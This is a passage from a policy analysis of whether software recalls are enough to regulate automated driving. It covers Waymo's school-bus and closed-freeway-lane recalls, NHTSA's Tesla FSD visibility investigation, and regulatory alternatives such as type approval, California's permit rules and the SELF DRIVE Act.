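The regression does not explain this incident, because the car had stopped and waited, and it moved only after a member of the remote staff gave it the wrong answer. A test of whether the new software still tried to clear the way for school buses might have found nothing wrong. Yet the car passed a school bus that was loading children, which the recall was supposed to prevent. An adequate fix may therefore need to cover the remote staff as well as the software, for example by giving them a better view of the bus or by having the car wait until its own cameras show the stop arm folded away.

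Five other vehicles passed the same bus during that stop. Human drivers evidently do this often, which is relevant to how dangerous Waymo's cars are but not to whether Waymo's fix worked.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, to examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the incidents that followed it. The agency said most of the school bus incidents it had identified took place after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished the update. The opening document lists eight citations from the Austin district, but Waymo's own count and the total are confidential, according to the blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

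The other public counts don't agree. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story, gives 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, although the Austin district had already reported 24 in January. Waymo's 12 included only citations it attributed to the regression. The counts differ partly because a citation, a violation recorded by a bus camera and an incident in Waymo's logs are different things.

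Incidents could also have become less frequent after the fix even though most of them came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before Waymo finished replacing it. Nearly a year then passed before NHTSA opened the query, including about nine months of school. If 60% of the incidents came after the fix and were spread over those nine months, the monthly rate would have fallen by about two-thirds. If NHTSA's data stop earlier in the year, the fall would be smaller, or there might have been none. NHTSA can presumably calculate the change from the incident dates, but outsiders can't.

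Even a large fall in violations might not be enough, since Waymo's remedy was meant to keep the cars stationary until the bus had finished its stop. The company says it has made "significant improvements" around school buses and has received no citations since March. This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car receives a citation only if someone catches the violation. If updates after the recall made the difference, NHTSA could also ask Waymo, as it asked Tesla, why the later updates were not part of the remedy.

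Outsiders can check a software fix unusually easily when the problem involves school buses. In the January incident, the bus had cameras made to record vehicles that pass its stop arms, and the school district had a strong reason to complain. Only Tesla has comparable cameras pointed at inattentive Autopilot drivers, and only in some cases.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo recalled its software twice in 2026 because its cars drove into closed parts of freeways. The first recall followed two groups of incidents, which Waymo described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix in April, cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones six times. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars got information about closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that separated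 an open lane from a closed one. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

The cars had either failed to recognize the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding some other hazard on the freeway. The second explanation resembles the school-bus fault, in which the software prioritized making way for other vehicles over staying stopped.

Waymo filed the recall on 17 June without a finished remedy. It started updating the cars on 16 June, began returning them to freeways on 25 June, and had updated the whole driverless fleet by 29 June, according to the amended report of 2 July. The new software was meant to recognize construction zones better, give them higher priority, and slow the car if it might already be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a zone.

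The problem recurred about three months later. Waymo recorded eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more followed on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo filed a second recall that month.

| | June recall (26E035) | November recall (26E086) |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 3,871, with the fifth-generation system | 4,488, with the fifth- or sixth-generation system |
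| Defect | Entering freeway construction zones and driving through them at speed | Entering a closed freeway lane and continuing to drive in it |
| Incidents described | 13 in April and May | 11 in October and November |
| Interim measure | Restricted freeway driving | No freeway driving |
| Software fix | On all driverless cars by 29 June | Still in development in late November |

The two defects are nearly the same. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, Waymo said that the November recall concerned "unusual circumstances" and reported no collisions or injuries. The June fix may have handled the situations from the spring, and the fall incidents may have had other causes. A later release may also have brought the fault back. Waymo's cars were still driving into closed lanes in the fall even though the June recall had a completion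 rate of 100%.

On the same day, Waymo filed a separate recall for cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. It had already fixed that software before filing, as with the school buses. The two November recalls show that a company can install a fix before filing if it has one, and otherwise has to reduce the danger some other way.

Waymo addressed the closed-lane problem by keeping its cars off freeways. It sets the conditions under which its cars drive, so it can rule out freeways for the whole fleet, and no private owner can override the decision. The faulty behavior is still in the software, but a car that never enters a freeway can't drive into a closed freeway lane. The restriction is also easy to check, because anyone who sees a driverless Waymo on a freeway knows that the restriction has failed. Tesla's pause in releasing FSD Beta in 2023 was a weaker measure,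 because existing users could keep driving with it.

Waymo had used a similar approach for flooded roads that spring. On faster roads, its cars might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). By 20 April, Waymo had tightened the weather limits on where its cars could drive and updated their maps. Such a restriction is harder to get right because a road can flood before anyone updates the map. NHTSA accepted it only as an interim remedy and required Waymo to file an amended report describing the permanent remedy.

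A restriction also delays finding out whether the new software works. While the cars stay off freeways, there is no evidence from real traffic of how they handle closed lanes there, so Waymo has to rely on simulation and other testing to decide when they can return. Waymo made that decision itself in June, and the incidents resumed in the fall. This time California has barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, so the company can't decide alone when they return there.

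## Whether recalls are enough to regulate machine-learned driving software

People who argue about over-the-air recalls often confuse three claims: that "recall" is the wrong word for a remote update, that such recalls are useful, and that they are enough as the main way to regulate driving software. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has objected to the word for more than a decade, but NHTSA insists on a recall filing whatever the update is called. The claim that recalls are enough is closer to federal practice than to anyone's stated view, because neither Congress nor NHTSA has adopted a stronger rule.

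### The dispute over the word

In January 2014, Tesla sent an update to keep Model S charging equipment from overheating. Musk denied that Tesla was physically recalling any cars and suggested that "the word recall needs to be recalled", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *No Model S recall, Tesla says*. In September 2022, after Tesla recalled 1.1 million cars for another remote fix, he called the terminology "outdated & inaccurate", according to Fortune (2023). The day after NHTSA announced the FSD Beta recall in 2023, he called the word "anachronistic and just flat wrong", according to The Hill's *Musk says calling NHTSA Tesla action a recall ‘flat wrong’*. He also agreed with a Twitter user who wanted a separate term for software fixes.

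A manufacturer's main legal duties in a recall are to notify people of the defect and to remedy it, and both make as much sense for software as for brakes. Musk has a point that "recall" is an odd word in ordinary English when the cars stay where they are, and a new name would do little harm if it came with the same public filing, letter and right to a refund. It might even help, because an owner who gets several recall letters about software the car has already installed may stop opening them, including the one about an air bag. The danger is that a company would treat the new name as a reason not to file. Tesla did not file for its emergency-light update in 2021.

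### What recalls do well

A remote recall is fast and reaches nearly everyone. The 1.1 million cars in the 2022 recall were about a third of all the cars Tesla had ever built. Fortune (2022) reported that such a recall would be an "enormous logistical challenge" for other carmakers, while Tesla could send out the fix at the push of a button.

NHTSA can also enforce the legal duty against a company that disagrees. In January 2021, Tesla refused NHTSA's request to recall about 135,000 cars whose touchscreens could go dark, disabling the backup camera and the defroster controls. NHTSA began the process of holding a public hearing and taking Tesla to court, and within a month Tesla agreed to replace the processors, while still denying any safety threat. Transport Topics' *US Regulators Seek Answers From Tesla Over Lack of Recall* recounts this episode and notes that a public recall lets owners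 check that the repair has been done and warns prospective buyers.

Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon professor who studies automated vehicle safety, told the same outlet in 2021 that every company now "has exposure every time they do an over-the-air update", because NHTSA might decide weeks later that the update was a "stealth recall". If he is right, the duty to file affects many updates that NHTSA never examines.

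Recalls also let companies improve their software without asking permission. Waymo wrote its school-bus fix and installed it on every affected car within a few weeks. If a regulator had needed to approve the new version first, the cars would have either stayed off the road or kept driving with the old fault. Recalls also don't require anyone to define good driving in advance, which nobody has managed to do, and the same law works for a carburetor that catches fire and a neural network that misjudges yellow lights.

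### Objections to relying on them

Recalls usually come after something has gone wrong, not because the law requires it but because someone has to notice the fault first. Waymo monitors its own fleet closely and found the cause of its school-bus problem within weeks. NHTSA needed more than two years for Autopilot, which is used in privately owned cars whose crashes often go unreported. The delay is therefore a much bigger problem for driver assistance, which is in far more cars, than for robotaxis.

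The manufacturer also describes the defect and chooses the remedy. This is partly unavoidable because the manufacturer knows the software best. NHTSA can demand data, require an amended report or open a recall query. But Tesla left the cause blank in both of its large 2023 recalls, so the agency had no stated cause to check. Drivers may not supply the missing information either. In 2021 NHTSA ordered Tesla to explain the nondisclosure agreements it had owners sign to test Full Self-Driving, because they might have stopped owners from giving the agency safety information.

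A more technical objection is that retraining a neural network to fix the behavior named in a recall can change other behaviors that the filing does not cover. The filing describes only the particular behaviors that someone complained about, such as rolling past stop signs. In conventional software, an engineer can sometimes change the rule for one behavior and leave the rest alone. A neural network may have no separate rule for stop signs. Training adjusts a very large number of weights that many behaviors share, so examples meant to teach longer stops can also change how the car merges or yields.

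Manufacturers can guard against this by testing the new version on a large set of recorded and simulated situations and looking for any that it handles worse than the old one did. Tesla evidently does something similar. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla in July 2026, NHTSA observed that the company's internal documents frequently use "regressions" as a metric. The agency asked Tesla to define the term, state whether the definition had changed and supply any comparisons between versions. These are good questions, but NHTSA asked them about 20 months after it first opened the investigation.

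No outside body tests a new version of driving software before the public gets it. NHTSA can buy a car and test its brakes against a federal standard, but it has no such test for the software.

Outside testing is much better at catching faults that people expect, such as running a stop sign, than faults no one has thought to test for. In the fall of 2025, Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and the company reported 12 school-bus citations over about seven weeks, or roughly one per 1.2 million miles. At that rate, a 50,000-mile test would have had about a 4% chance of producing a citation. The chance of seeing a violation was higher, since some surely went uncited, but a test of that length could still easily have missed the fault. A tester who thought to stage the right scenario with a school bus might have found it in an afternoon.

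### Poor visibility and the limits of an update

All of this assumes that better software could fix the defect. An open investigation of Tesla's FSD raises the possibility that it can't.

FSD relies entirely on cameras to detect the road. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it gave its cars a "degradation detection system", software meant to recognize when conditions such as glare or airborne dust impair the cameras and to warn the driver. ODI opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility. On 18 March 2026, it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars.

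By then ODI had counted nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another, and it planned to examine six more incidents. In the crashes it had reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or alerted the driver only immediately before impact, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Tesla's responses revealed more such crashes, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

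The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA seven months later, under the standing order on crashes involving driving automation, and began developing an update to the detection system the day after reporting it. The company has since told ODI that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it.

The update might have affected three of the nine crashes, which does not mean it would have prevented them, and it apparently would not have affected the other six. Nine crashes are also too few to give a meaningful percentage. Tesla told ODI that limits in its data and labeling had kept it from identifying such crashes consistently, and ODI believes this may have led to underreporting.

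The six crashes don't prove that the cameras are inadequate, because the images may have contained enough information for a better network to use. When NHTSA closed the preliminary evaluation, it noted that Tesla had announced a "direct photon-counting" capability in April 2025 that Tesla said eliminated the problem of glare. But if the images contain no trace of the car ahead, retraining the network won't enable it to detect the car.

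The July letter bears directly on this question. NHTSA asked how far FSD's sensors can detect and classify objects in clear weather, fog, smoke and direct sunlight, and which versions of Tesla's hardware can use the photon-counting update. It also asked for everything connected with a document Tesla had already handed over, titled "Radar Saves Us". The letter doesn't say what the document contains, but NHTSA considers the document relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system.

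If the cameras turn out to be the problem, Tesla could in principle add another sensor, which would mean a garage visit for up to 3.2 million cars. It could also prevent FSD from driving in poor visibility. Waymo similarly decided to stay off freeways, but freeways are marked on a map, whereas FSD would have to detect glare or dust itself, which it allegedly fails to do. A recall could require either remedy, so recall law can address a hardware limit. However, the cheap and quick over-the-air recalls that make the system look so well suited to software might not be able to fix the problem.

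In March 2026, ODI still didn't know when Tesla had released the detection update or which cars had it. A recall would have put both on record. By early December, the investigation had apparently not led to a recall or been closed.

### Approval before release

In Europe, a government authority must approve a type of vehicle or driving system before it goes on sale, a process called type approval. Two United Nations regulations extend this to software. One of them, Regulation 156, which the European Union has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022, requires an authority to audit how the manufacturer manages updates. Before releasing an update, the manufacturer must work out whether it affects anything the authority approved and, if it does, go back to the authority.

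Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, requires Level 2 systems to monitor whether the driver is paying attention. The authority checks the manufacturer's safety documentation and tests the system on a track and on public roads. An authority applying the regulation would have examined Autopilot's weak driver monitoring before any customer used Autopilot.

Type approval can delay safety fixes as well as new features. It also leaves the manufacturer some discretion, because the company first judges whether an update affects the approval, much as an American manufacturer first judges whether its vehicles have a defect.

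The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a process for software that keeps changing. Since December 2022, the law has allowed a company to submit a "predetermined change control plan" along with a medical device. Under FDA guidance for machine-learning devices, the plan should describe the changes the company intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. A change outside the plan may need one.

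Approving changes in advance would work well for some driving updates. For example, a company could commit to retraining its stop-sign detector and releasing the result only if it passes a fixed set of tests without performing worse elsewhere. Advance approval would be a poor fit for broader updates, such as the release that carried Tesla's FSD Beta fix. That release also replaced the company's whole highway driving system, and few plans could describe such a change precisely enough to be approved in advance. Medical software also tends to have a narrower job. A program that looks for strokes on brain scans can be scored on scans with known answers, but city traffic has no comparable set of correct answers.

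### California's permits and the freeway order

California requires a robotaxi company to have a permit before it carries the public. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted stricter rules on 28 April 2026. For ordinary-sized vehicles, a company must complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). It must also submit a safety case, which is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe. The DMV can have outside experts review it.

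The California DMV's rules, *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, list the later changes that need approval, including driving on a new type of road, in a new area, at new hours, or more than 15 mph above the approved maximum speed. For these changes, the company has to update its safety case and test for another 25,000 miles. But the list does not include new software that changes how a car behaves on roads it already uses. Even under these rules, Waymo could have released the update that caused its school-bus problem without asking California first.

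The California DMV's power to react is stronger. When it acted against the robotaxi company Cruise in 2023, it could only suspend or revoke a permit, according to the California State Assembly. Now it can restrict one part of a company's operations, and it can do so immediately if it finds an imminent hazard.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working, according to KQED's *‘Hazard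 to Public Safety’* (2026). Waymo said that nobody was hurt on Route 101 and that its cars hit nothing there. It then paused freeway rides in its other markets too, although the DMV has no authority outside California.

The order took effect six days after the Burlingame incident and before Waymo filed its federal recall. More importantly, it puts the burden of proof on Waymo. In a recall query, NHTSA has to establish that a fix was inadequate, usually while the cars keep driving. Under the California order, the cars stay off the freeway until Waymo shows the DMV that they can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo can request a hearing, but the restriction stays in force while it waits. This seems more sensible for a fault that has already come back once.

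California's oversight is still a reaction to incidents. The DMV noted that the November incidents came after similar ones in May had led to restrictions and corrective actions, so the oversight did not prevent a recurrence.

The restriction may also reduce safety. Waymo claims that its driverless cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That figure covers all its driverless miles, so it may not hold for freeways. If it does, some passengers are now making the same trips in more dangerous cars. Still, the industry has not treated the rules as prohibitive. Jeff Farrah, who heads the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, said they gave companies a "clear, workable path to test and deploy", according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

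California's DMV can immediately suspend the permit for vehicles whose driving system is under an open federal recall. This makes a recall more consequential, but it also gives a company a reason to install the fix before it files the recall, or to persuade itself that it has no defect to report.

### Safety cases in Congress

The SELF DRIVE Act would bring safety cases into federal law. According to PolicyRisk's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, the bill as introduced in February 2026 would require one for every version of an automated driving system before sale, covering topics including the sensors, the conditions in which the system can drive and an analysis of hazards. The bill was in committee that spring, and a House member has since proposed replacing its entire text, in U.S. Congress' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026). The bill will lapse if this Congress doesn't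 pass it before ending in early January 2027.

Much would depend on what counts as a new version. A company that updates its software every few weeks would constantly be writing safety cases if every release counted, and these might become a formality. If only major releases counted, a routine update like Waymo's in August 2025 might not need one. Manufacturers would also certify their own safety cases, according to an analysis of the draft bill that Smart Cities Dive reported. But the company would still have to write down its reasoning before release, and NHTSA could later compare that reasoning with what the cars did.

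According to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, the bill would apply only to systems at automation levels 3 to 5. California's permit rules also exclude Level 2. So as long as a human driver has to supervise FSD, neither would require anyone to examine a new version of it for the 3.2 million cars in EA26002.

The draft would also have barred states from regulating automated vehicles that have a safety case on file with NHTSA, though it might have left them some power over vehicles already in use. If that exception were narrow, a company could avoid an order like California's by filing a self-certified safety case.
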